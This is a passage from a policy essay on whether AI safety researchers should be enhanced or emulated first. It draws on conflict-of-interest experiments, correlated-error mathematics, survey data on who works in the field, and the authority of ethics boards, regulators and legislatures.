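This objection is fairly weak against the rule because outsiders could check that hospitals were short of staff and that an infected nurse couldn't work. The rule also didn't follow professional rank. The American vaccine priority covered hospital cleaners and kitchen staff, and Emanuel and colleagues' emphasis on the front line would give lower priority to a professor of medicine who saw no patients.

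The argument is much weaker for ventilators. New York State's 2015 guidelines rejected priority for health workers, partly because anyone ill enough to need a ventilator probably wouldn't recover in time to help in the same emergency. Another concern was that health workers might take every ventilator in some places, leaving none for anyone else, including children.

Adult gene editing could be more like the ventilator than the vaccine if researchers received it too late to finish their work before someone built a dangerous AI. The condition about replacement is also difficult to apply. A safety researcher is hard to replace when only a few years remain, but a fast emulation of a good mathematician could learn the field in weeks.

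### How interest changes judgement

Experiments suggest that people can favour themselves without noticing. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study of fair pay by David Messick and Keith Sentis. Participants learned that one person had received $25 for seven hours' work, then decided how much to pay another who had worked ten. They thought $35.24 was fair when they had worked the ten hours themselves, but only $30.29 when the other person had.

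Payment at the same hourly rate would be $35.71. People chose almost exactly that amount for their own work, but for someone else they chose about halfway between that amount and equal pay. Equal hourly rates and equal pay are both respectable principles, so people have trouble noticing their own bias. Similarly, someone choosing among safety researchers could emphasise experience, fresh thinking or willingness to take risks, and might sincerely prefer whichever favours their friends.

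Babcock and colleagues then tested a remedy on 98 business students. They paired the students and gave both members of each pair the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a reward. On average, the plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle.

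Other pairs first read a warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list some of their own. The gap between their guesses was smaller, at $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponent to have it but thought they were immune. That result is awkward for rationalists, who have spent years reading and writing about bias. Practising lawyers don't seem to be immune either, according to research that Stark and Milyavsky cite.

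Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (details are in Cain's dissertation of the same title). The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, but the advisers' pay varied.

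| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion (true average: $18.16) | Suggestion compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated to make up for it, while others may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. An estimator who knew about the conflict would have had to discount the advice by an extra $4 to do as well as one who didn't. People generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should.

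These participants were students guessing the contents of jars for small sums. Disclosure worked better in later experiments where advisers could build a reputation or estimators could punish bad advice. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, point out that advisers in those studies often gave answers that everyone could see were false. In real life, most biased advice is sincere and hard to prove wrong.

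Advice about alignment falls into that category, because nobody can yet check whether a researcher's ideas would work on a superintelligence. Disclosing that "I might be one of the people selected" is therefore useful information but weak protection. Disclosure seems to work better if advisers can give up the conflicting interest. In another set of experiments, when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, those who had to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

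### Testing a selection rule

The cases suggest some questions to ask whenever the people recommending a rule might benefit from it.

| Question | Stanford | Peru | Argentina | ZMapp | Health-worker priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone set the rule before knowing the recipients? | Yes | No | Yes, but the minister ignored it | No | Yes |
| Did outsiders apply it? | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
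| Would its authors accept it if it left them out? | Unclear | Unlikely, given the secrecy | Unlikely | Khan's doctors weren't candidates | Probably, since outsiders could check the reasons |
| Did recipients bear serious risks? | Few | Some, since trials were unfinished | Few | Yes | Yes, mainly from their work |
| Did anyone check the public benefit? | Only after the protest | No | No | Only whether patients lived | Partly, through infections and staffing |

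The strongest version of the researchers-first proposal does badly on the first question. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* names four people who might receive a tested technique but gives no rule for selecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares do much better, because most of the techniques on their reading list would benefit people who haven't been born.

Leaving names out of a selection rule isn't enough to make it impartial, as Stanford's formula shows. A committee could award points for years spent on alignment, influential papers and recommendations from colleagues, and anyone in the field could predict the winners. Before adopting a rule, the committee would be wise to test it on a list of real researchers, mathematicians and engineers, and publish what kinds of people rank highest. If they had all worked with the committee's members, the committee would need to justify the rule convincingly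 or change it.

Outsiders should then apply the rule, but it is a problem to find a body with both the authority and the knowledge to do so. They needn't judge everything. For instance, people with no background in alignment could score candidates' predictions about unpublished experiments against the results.

A survey could test whether supporters would accept a rule that excluded them. Pollsters would describe the same scheme to several hundred safety researchers, telling a random half that current researchers would be eligible and the other half that they wouldn't. If 70% of the first group supported it but only 40% of the second, self-interest would probably explain much of the difference, though some people might honestly think excluding researchers would ruin the scheme. Supporters could also list the weaknesses in their own case, as the students in Babcock and colleagues' study did,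 including the best reasons for choosing someone else.

### When going first is dangerous

An approved COVID vaccine was a fairly safe benefit by early 2021, but early enhancement might not be safe. Hundreds of gene edits in an adult brain could cause cancer or change someone's personality, and most proposed scans for emulation would kill the patient. Given these risks, a researcher who volunteers to go first is hard to accuse of ordinary greed.

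But the danger and the benefit may go to different people. Suppose the first ten recipients of a technique each have a 20% chance of death or serious brain damage, and the next hundred have a 1% chance because doctors have learned from the first ten. A selfish insider would want to be eleventh. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* suggests testing techniques on altruistic volunteers before famous researchers, which would put the researchers in that safer position. The volunteers might freely agree, but they would take most of the risk while the researchers got most of the advantage. The 2016 commenter, who wanted safety-minded people to take the early risks themselves, was fairer in this respect.

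If the best alignment researchers are as valuable as supporters think, it would be reckless to risk losing one in a first trial. Khan's doctors had a similar worry about what ZMapp might do to him. But the more valuable the researchers are, the stronger the case for testing on other people, who would then need a good answer about what they get in return. At a minimum, they should have the same claim as the researchers to the finished technique. Researchers who did join a trial should join on ordinary terms, including the chance of a placebo where one is possible, so that nobody could use Vizcarra's excuse.

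The promised public benefit will be the hardest to check. With vaccines, a hospital could count how many nurses were off sick. A scheme for enhancing researchers could compare recipients with similar people still waiting, by having independent reviewers judge their work without knowing who had done it. It could also state in advance what result would end the researchers' priority. These checks would show whether a technique did nothing or a recipient left for an AI company. They couldn't establish whether a theory of alignment would hold for a superintelligence, and a theory that does is the benefit supporters care about most. Gene edits would also remain even if the promised research never appeared.

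### Companies that meant to be careful

AI companies have already used a version of the argument that careful people should go first. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders didn't want Google to develop advanced AI without a counterweight. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, intending it to be more serious about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast, in which a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially".

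On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers complain in particular that Anthropic in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

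Nate Soares was one of them. This is consistent with his hope for a team of enhanced supergeniuses, because he wants AI development to stop first. Still, Hendrycks's warning could apply to any small group that believes it must be ahead for everyone's sake.

Anthropic has defended itself against similar criticism. After a researcher resigned in September and accused it of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. At the share listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that a stronger financial position only made the company more determined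 to do the right thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Some of the signatories also have interests, since they founded or run other AI companies, but that doesn't prove them wrong either.

Anthropic gets a mixed result on the same questions. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), its seven founders each hold shares worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If its systems caused a catastrophe, people who own no shares would suffer as much as those who do. The company warns investors about this risk, and some of its staff speak candidly about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for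 aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026). But the coin-jar experiments give little reason to treat candour as a safeguard.

A stronger safeguard would be an outsider who can overrule the people who benefit. Anthropic has a trust that can appoint four of its seven directors, which is more than most companies have. However, the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Giving safety researchers priority would require a check that they couldn't vote away, particularly if enhancement had made them more persuasive than their supervisors.

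## Checking how narrow the field is, and what that would cost

Even a selection process free of self-dealing could produce a group of ten people who think alike. People with the same training may overlook the same mistakes. They may also build their own values into a technology that affects everyone. And if they already like the idea of enhancement or uploading, they may underestimate its risks. A group could have one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

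### Who works on AI safety

Nobody has a list of all AI safety researchers, so the figures come from people who chose to answer a survey or apply to a programme. The most detailed survey of the field is still the one Berg and colleagues ran in early 2024. They found almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong and gave no response rate. One reader suspected that the survey had mostly reached junior people with time to spare, although about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and 18% said they led or helped lead an organisation.

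MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people a session with experienced mentors, has newer data on more people, but only those trying to enter the field. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four intakes up to summer 2026. The effective altruism community's 2024 survey covers more subjects, but many of its respondents work on poverty or animal welfare, so it describes the community around AI safety more than the field itself.

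| | Alignment researchers, 2024 | MATS applicants, summer 2026 | Effective altruists, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | About 125 | 1,373 who gave a gender, of about 2,200 | 2,078 |
| Men | 84% | 67% | 69% |
| Age | Mostly under 30 | No figures | Median 31 |
| Politics | 55% progressive, 3% conservative | No figures | 70% left, 4.5% right |
| Ethnicity | No figures | No clear figures | 75% white, 10% Asian |

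Berg and colleagues also put the ratio of men to women at about 9 to 1, which fits the 84% only if some respondents were non-binary or gave no answer. The gender mix is more even among newcomers. Women made up 24% of MATS applicants in the earliest of the four intakes and 31% in the latest, and they met the mentors' standard about as often as men did. But among the mentors in winter 2023–24, men outnumbered women 12 to 1. A scheme that enhanced established researchers would choose from a group more like the mentors than the applicants.

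The field is also highly educated. In the MATS intake before the latest, 36% of applicants had a master's as their highest degree and 28% were at doctoral level, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Among effective altruists who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one of the world's top 25.

The evidence on country and religion is poor. Berg and colleagues' respondents mostly named American or British employers, and none named an employer in China, which is unsurprising for an English-language survey on LessWrong. The survey of effective altruists didn't ask about religion in 2024, but in earlier years more than three-quarters of respondents were atheist, agnostic or otherwise not religious.

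Berg and colleagues also measured ethical outlook. Alignment researchers scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty, respect for authority and attachment to a community's customs. They varied widely in how much they valued individual liberty. More than 70% were unusually willing to wait for a larger reward, which makes sense for people who worry about the long-term future.

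### When ten people count as two

Suppose ten researchers each estimate how likely a safety test is to miss a deceptive AI. If their errors are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, so the average will be much more accurate than a typical guess. If they all had the same training, they may all guess too low, and averaging won't correct that.

Let *n* be the number of people and *r* the correlation between their errors. An *r* of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means that everyone makes the same errors. The group's average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

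effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If each person's error has variance *v* (a measure of how widely the errors spread), the average of *n* people has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the average of *m* independent people has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A hundred people count as | Limit, however many people join |
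|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit is 1/*r*, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

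Copies of one emulated researcher would start with the same knowledge and habits of thought, so their errors would be highly correlated. At *r* = 0.9, a thousand copies would count as only 1.1 independent opinions. They could still do a thousand people's work on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code that must pass a test. But if all thousand agreed that a superintelligence was safe, their agreement would be little better evidence than one person's opinion.

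Nobody seems to have measured *r* for safety researchers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on giving similar minds more time to think.

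People did better, with Kohli estimating that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. But these were paid online workers answering simple questions, and Kohli had to assume they were interchangeable. Safety researchers read the same forum and often comment on one another's drafts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) points out that people's predictions become more alike when they can see one another's, and the group can become less accurate.

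Choosing people from different organisations may not be enough. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on labels for online shopping and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's data, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs came from two different developers.

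Even a few people with different blind spots could help a lot, though. Suppose the errors of ten safety researchers have a correlation of 0.5, and a committee replaces two of them with outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with everyone else's, including each other's. The average correlation across the 45 pairs falls to 0.35, and the effective number rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Adding 90 more safety researchers to the original ten would have raised it only to 2.0. Even if the outsiders were worse judges, the new group would be at least as accurate as the original ten as long as the outsiders' typical errors were no more than about 2.3 times as large as the researchers'.

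This assumes that outsiders would make different errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a mathematical model of why judges agree, and the most important factor was how strongly the pieces of evidence available to them were correlated with one another. All the experimental evidence on alignment comes from AI systems weaker than a superintelligence. If those systems are misleading, they could mislead a chemist or a lawyer just as easily as an alignment researcher. Outsiders are more likely to catch mistakes that come from the field's training and habits.

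### Does diversity beat ability?

Researchers have to find ideas as well as judge them, and only one member of a team needs to find an idea for the team to have it. The best-known argument that diversity helps people find solutions comes from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a simple computer model.

Hong and Page simulated teams searching for high values among 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher followed a rule made of three numbers, such as 3, 7 and 10. They looked at the point 3 steps ahead and moved there if it had a higher value, then tried 7 steps, then 10, and kept going until none of the three moves helped. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. Teams with ten randomly picked rules reached values about 2 higher on average than teams with the ten best rules, because the best rules resembled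 one another and searchers using them tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals. Two of the conditions are that no searcher always finds the best point, and that whenever one gets stuck somewhere worse, another can improve on it. People have since cited the theorem in support of diversity in universities, companies and governments.

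The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has very little content. Its assumptions guarantee that a varied team never gets stuck for good, while the "team" of best individuals is effectively many copies of one searcher, who does get stuck. She also thought the computer model showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, and that none of this mathematics justified claims about real people. In 2019 Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness by showing that teams chosen for their different rules did better than teams chosen at random.

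Another 2019 result, from Patrick Grim and colleagues, including Singer, matters more for choosing researchers. They varied how random the circle was. On Hong and Page's circle, a searcher who is good at one problem is hardly more likely to be good at the next. When nearby points had similar values, expertise carried over between problems, and teams of the best searchers could beat diverse ones.

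The effect of diversity on a team of alignment researchers therefore depends on how far experience with today's models carries over to superintelligence. The committee should mostly choose the best people it can find if that experience carries over well, and care more about variety if it doesn't. Thompson argues convincingly that the theorem proves little about ten different human experts. But her description of the losing team fits a thousand copies of one emulated researcher almost exactly, so the theorem is useful in that case even if it is obvious.

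Searchers in the model can also tell immediately whether a new point is better, which alignment researchers often can't. A more varied team would probably produce more ideas, but it would still have to judge them, which raises the problem of shared errors again.

Even researchers who differ in sex or ethnicity may approach a problem in the same way, for example if they come from the same doctoral programme. Sex and approach are somewhat related, though. In Berg and colleagues' survey, women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think that the work requires a background in computer science, mathematics or engineering. Very few women took part, so this is weak evidence.

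### Whose values would count

A group could make no technical mistakes and still have values that most people don't share. Some alignment work is fairly neutral, because a method for getting an AI to follow instructions should work for anyone's instructions. But someone has to decide whose instructions the AI obeys, what it refuses to do and how it handles disagreements.

The treatment of animals is one example. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 46% of respondents were vegetarian or vegan, compared with about 5% of American adults in a 2023 Gallup poll. If people from this community wrote a superintelligence's goals, it might treat factory farming as one of the world's worst emergencies. They may well be right, but most people would still expect a say before a machine acted on that view.

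The low scores for traditionalism raise a similar problem. About three-quarters of the world's population identifies with a religion, and many people care deeply about custom and authority. Even very compassionate researchers who don't share those attachments could unknowingly damage things that others value.

Safety researchers' priorities also seem unusual within AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, meaning risks such as human extinction. Some of the other respondents may take extinction seriously but worry more about something else. Even so, enhancing safety researchers first would give extra ability to people whose main concern differs from that of most AI researchers.

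Preventing extinction serves almost everyone, whatever their religion or politics. That is a good reason to let an unrepresentative group work on safety, just as patients don't need their surgeon to share their views. But it doesn't justify letting the group decide what an aligned AI should do afterwards. Recruiting more widely would help only a little with that, because no ten people can represent eight billion. It would be more effective not to let the researchers make those decisions.

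### When supporters judge the technology

People who worry about AI safety are often enthusiastic about enhancement and uploading too. A commenter in the 2016 LessWrong discussion of self-editing emulations thought that people who wanted to upload their brains overlapped strongly with people concerned about AI safety. Another replied that people concerned about AI safety probably do tend to like the idea of uploading, but that most people who like the idea aren't thinking about superintelligence.

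The general public is less keen on enhancement. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Of those asked, 56% said widespread use would be bad for society, and 13% said it would be good. Berg and colleagues report no figures on what alignment researchers think of enhancement, so the size of the gap is unknown.

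This problem differs from self-dealing because it could affect even someone with no chance of being chosen. For instance, people disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person as the original. An experiment couldn't settle this, since the emulation would probably remember being the original either way. If everyone on a panel thinks it would be the same person, they could be careful and honest and still not count the original's death, which others consider the main harm.

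The danger grows if several groups can go ahead without one another's agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this in 2016 as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose a technique would do more harm than good, and each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and Sandberg also wrote the standard roadmap for emulation, so supporters of the technology can recognize this danger.

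Some of the harshest criticism has in fact come from within the community, including the Effective Altruism Forum post against emulation research. Opponents aren't neutral either. Someone who thinks that altering a healthy brain is always wrong will not be persuaded by a good trial result. (Political and historical objections to transhumanism, the movement in favour of such changes, are a separate matter.)

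A review panel could include both people who would refuse enhancement or emulation for themselves and people who would accept it. Before a trial began, each member could write down which results would change their mind. If no result would change a member's mind, the others should know that before they weigh that member's advice.

### How much wider recruitment would help

Defenders of the field can point out that safety researchers already disagree about a lot. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in the field answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

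One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who shared a cluster of ideas, and guessed that the cluster made up only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed groups outside that cluster, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. If they are right, a committee could get a good deal of variety without leaving the field by taking one or two people from each group.

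But people who disagree about the size of the risk can still make the same mistakes. One researcher might put it at 10% and another at 90%, while both overlook the same flaw in a safety test. The survey also had no very low estimates. According to another comment, estimates from specialists and skilled forecasters in an earlier tournament ranged from almost zero to 37%, although that question covered only extinction caused by AI.

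Some researchers who gave written answers to Berg and colleagues described their community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thinkers. More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should draw on more disciplines. AE Studio, which promotes itself as pursuing neglected approaches, says that money and talent are concentrated on a handful of research programmes. It also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before AGI. If so, most of them are not overconfident in those methods.

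The strongest argument against wider recruitment, that alignment needs rare skills which a panel chosen for its variety might lack, was more convincing a few years ago. By one count, the three main machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three still to come this year. Five of the nine had a visible link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with 150, or about one in six, of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

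So hundreds of people outside the usual circle already have many of the relevant skills. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract. Many of the papers are about faults in present systems, so some of the people who wrote them may have little interest in superintelligence, but they would still need much less training than a string theorist.

To reach people whom insiders don't know, a committee would have to be careful with personal recommendations. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions and found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind. But these references only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings, and mostly duplicated what the rest of the application showed. Relying on them would favour people insiders already knew, with little gain in quality.

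The committee could instead ask candidates to predict the results of unpublished alignment experiments, as suggested earlier. Their answers would show how accurate each person was and whose errors coincided. About 100 questions would usually be enough to tell a correlation of 0.5 between two candidates' errors from one of 0.1. The committee could start with the most accurate candidate, then look for people who were nearly as accurate but made their mistakes on different questions. It still wouldn't know whether the people it chose would all be wrong together about a superintelligence.

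## Finding someone with the authority to confirm the choice

A committee that had picked its ten candidates would still need four permissions, none of which it could give itself. Someone has to decide that the technique is safe enough to try on a person. The volunteers have to consent. Someone has to decide that safety researchers may have the technique before other people who want it. And someone has to decide what the group may do with its later discoveries, such as using them to help a company build a superintelligence.

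In ordinary medicine the first two are usually enough. If a regulator approves a heart drug and a patient agrees to take it, hardly anyone else has reason to object. But an enhanced researcher might shape a technology that affects everybody, and neither the surgeon nor the volunteer can consent to that on other people's behalf.

### What each authority can approve

| Authority | Is it safe enough? | Is the consent valid? | May this group go first? | May it act on what it learns? |
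|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and funders | No | Researchers can consent for themselves | Only with their own money | Only in their own work |
| A company | No | No | Often decides in practice, through price and supply | Only in its own projects, within the law |
| A research ethics committee | Yes, for a trial | Yes, for a trial | Only for places in the trial | No |
| A medicines regulator | Yes | Partly, through rules for trials | No | No |
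| A legislature | Sets the standard | Sets the standard | Yes, in its own country | Yes, in its own country |
| An international body | Mostly advises | Mostly advises | Mostly advises | Only if states give it the power |
| A citizens' assembly | No | No | Advises | Advises |

Funders have more influence than the table suggests. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme at Stanford in which applicants to a large AI funding programme received no money until they had discussed their project's risks to society with a panel drawn from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But the funder kept the final decision, and a researcher with another wealthy backer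 could avoid the panel.

A company that owned an enhancement technique could decide who went first by setting a high price or keeping the first doses for its own staff. In 2015 Elizabeth Parrish, chief executive of the American company BioViva, announced that she had received two experimental anti-ageing gene therapies in Colombia, out of reach of American regulators. She could at least consent for herself, but an employee whose boss offered enhancement might worry that they would miss a promotion if they refused.

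In November 2025 UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology, technology that interacts with the nervous system. It calls for any use at work to be strictly voluntary, with workers sharing in the decision, and for rules on enhancement that don't worsen inequality. These are sensible conditions for an AI company that wanted to enhance its safety team. But the Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, *Mind over machine*, 2025), so a company could ignore it unless its government had put the conditions into law.

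### What an ethics committee has to leave out

Americans call the committee that reviews research on people an institutional review board. Its duties come from the Common Rule, a federal regulation set out in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A board needs at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are outside science and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. University officials may block research that the board has approved, but they can't let research go ahead without its approval.

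The board therefore has a great deal of power over safety and consent. It also has some say over who goes first, because it must find that the selection of subjects is equitable. It could object to a trial that admitted only alignment researchers. But its decision would determine only who entered the trial, not who received the technique afterward.

The board has no authority over what the group does next. Under the regulation, a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Yet the same paragraph requires it to consider the importance of the knowledge that may result. A board could therefore count learning how to raise intelligence as a benefit of a trial, but it couldn't count the possible later use of the method to dominate others as a risk.

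The clause has a reasonable purpose, since a few people at a hospital are badly placed to forecast politics and might otherwise block research just because it was controversial. But it means a board's approval shows only that a trial's volunteers would be treated properly. Bernstein and colleagues set up the Stanford panel partly to fill this gap.

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Justice Department's version of the rule, as it stood on eCFR in July 2026, includes the clause. Most privately funded trials would still be subject to it, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same wording in its rules for drug and device trials.

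Emulation could also escape review because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual. If a team waited for a volunteer to die and then scanned the preserved brain, it might not need a board's approval for the scan or for anything it later did to the emulation. If the scan itself killed the volunteer, consent would be no defence in nearly every country. Countries that permit assisted dying generally restrict it to people who are terminally ill or suffering badly, so a healthy person who wanted to work on alignment wouldn't qualify.

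Even a careful consent form has limits. American research volunteers must be free to leave a study at any time, but someone with edited neurons can only stop going to check-ups and can't get the old DNA back. For an emulation, leaving might mean being switched off. If one copy wanted to stop and another wanted to continue, the original person's consent wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### How regulators treat healthy adults

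The United States, Britain and the European Union have no separate approval route for enhancement, so a developer would have to use rules that legislators mostly wrote with patients in mind.

American law is the most accommodating of enhancement. It defines drugs to include products meant to affect any function of the body, whether or not they treat a disease. For example, the FDA approved Botox for frown lines in 2002. The agency would probably accept much less risk in a healthy person than in a dying one. But once it has approved a product for patients, doctors may generally prescribe that product for other purposes. If a gene therapy for Alzheimer's disease turned out to improve memory in healthy people, the first people enhanced could be those with a willing doctor and enough money.

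EU and British law also define medicines to include substances that modify how the body works. In a 2014 case about synthetic cannabis, the EU's highest court ruled that such a substance counts as a medicine only if it can benefit health. Nobody has established whether greater intelligence would count as a health benefit. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, is a clearer obstacle to gene editing. Article 13 permits changes to a person's genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. Around 30 countries have ratified the treaty, including France and Spain, but Britain and Germany have not signed it.

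The EU is also strict about brain stimulation. The European Commission (2022) moved stimulators without a medical purpose from the lowest risk class to the highest, class III. Six member states had requested this in July 2022, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman later proposed that the Commission check whether the latest evidence supports the change. In Britain, a stimulator sold only to improve concentration has generally come under ordinary product safety law.

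All these rules mainly concern whether a product would harm the person using it. A regulator could find a technique equally safe for someone who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe and someone who wanted to cause one.

### Parliaments and the world beyond them

A legislature could decide who goes first and what they may do, and leave the medical details to specialists. Britain took roughly this approach to mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use a small amount of a donor's DNA to prevent a mother from passing on certain severe diseases. After scientific reviews and a public consultation in 2012, the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 in 2015 to allow it. A specialist regulator now licenses the clinic and considers each family's case.

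This worked because members of parliament only had to decide whether to allow the technique at all, not judge embryos or choose patients. Voters could remove them if they disliked the decision. For a scheme to enhance researchers, a parliament could set the purpose, the number of places and the conditions for ending it.

But the mitochondrial vote mainly affected families in Britain. If American researchers helped to build a superintelligence, people in Kenya and Indonesia would live with the results, though they have no representatives in Congress. Few international bodies could confirm the choice on behalf of everyone affected. The United Nations Security Council can bind every member state when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are the leading rivals in AI.

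### What would make a decision legitimate

A body can have legal power without having a good claim to use it. Legitimacy is a body's right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even if they disagree. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives the most useful account of legitimacy for a decision that crosses borders. It distinguishes this right from the mere belief that a body has it, because a popular body could still be illegitimate.

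They reject three simple tests. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments abuse their own people and can't pass on a right they lack. The consent of democratic states is better, but weak democracies often can't realistically refuse, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. A worldwide democracy would address the neglect of foreigners, but the institutions to run one don't exist.

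Buchanan and Keohane propose a more complicated standard, which requires the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three conditions. A body must not persist in serious injustices, must broadly do what it says it does, and must not provide clearly less benefit than a feasible alternative would. It also has to give outsiders the information they need to check all this, and let them challenge its goals as well as its performance. The three conditions count towards legitimacy by degrees, so a body could fall a little short on one and still deserve support.

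A panel choosing researchers for enhancement might satisfy the first condition by refusing volunteers whose employers had pressured them. The benefits condition is harder to meet, because the panel would have to show that enhancing researchers was better than, say, spending the same money on hiring more of them. The panel would fail the honesty condition if it promised an open competition and then chose people its members already knew.

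Buchanan and Keohane also warn that a body can be accountable to the wrong people. Their example is the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors more than to the people its decisions affect. A panel that depended on AI safety donors could publish its minutes and pass every audit and still answer mainly to people who already favoured the scheme.

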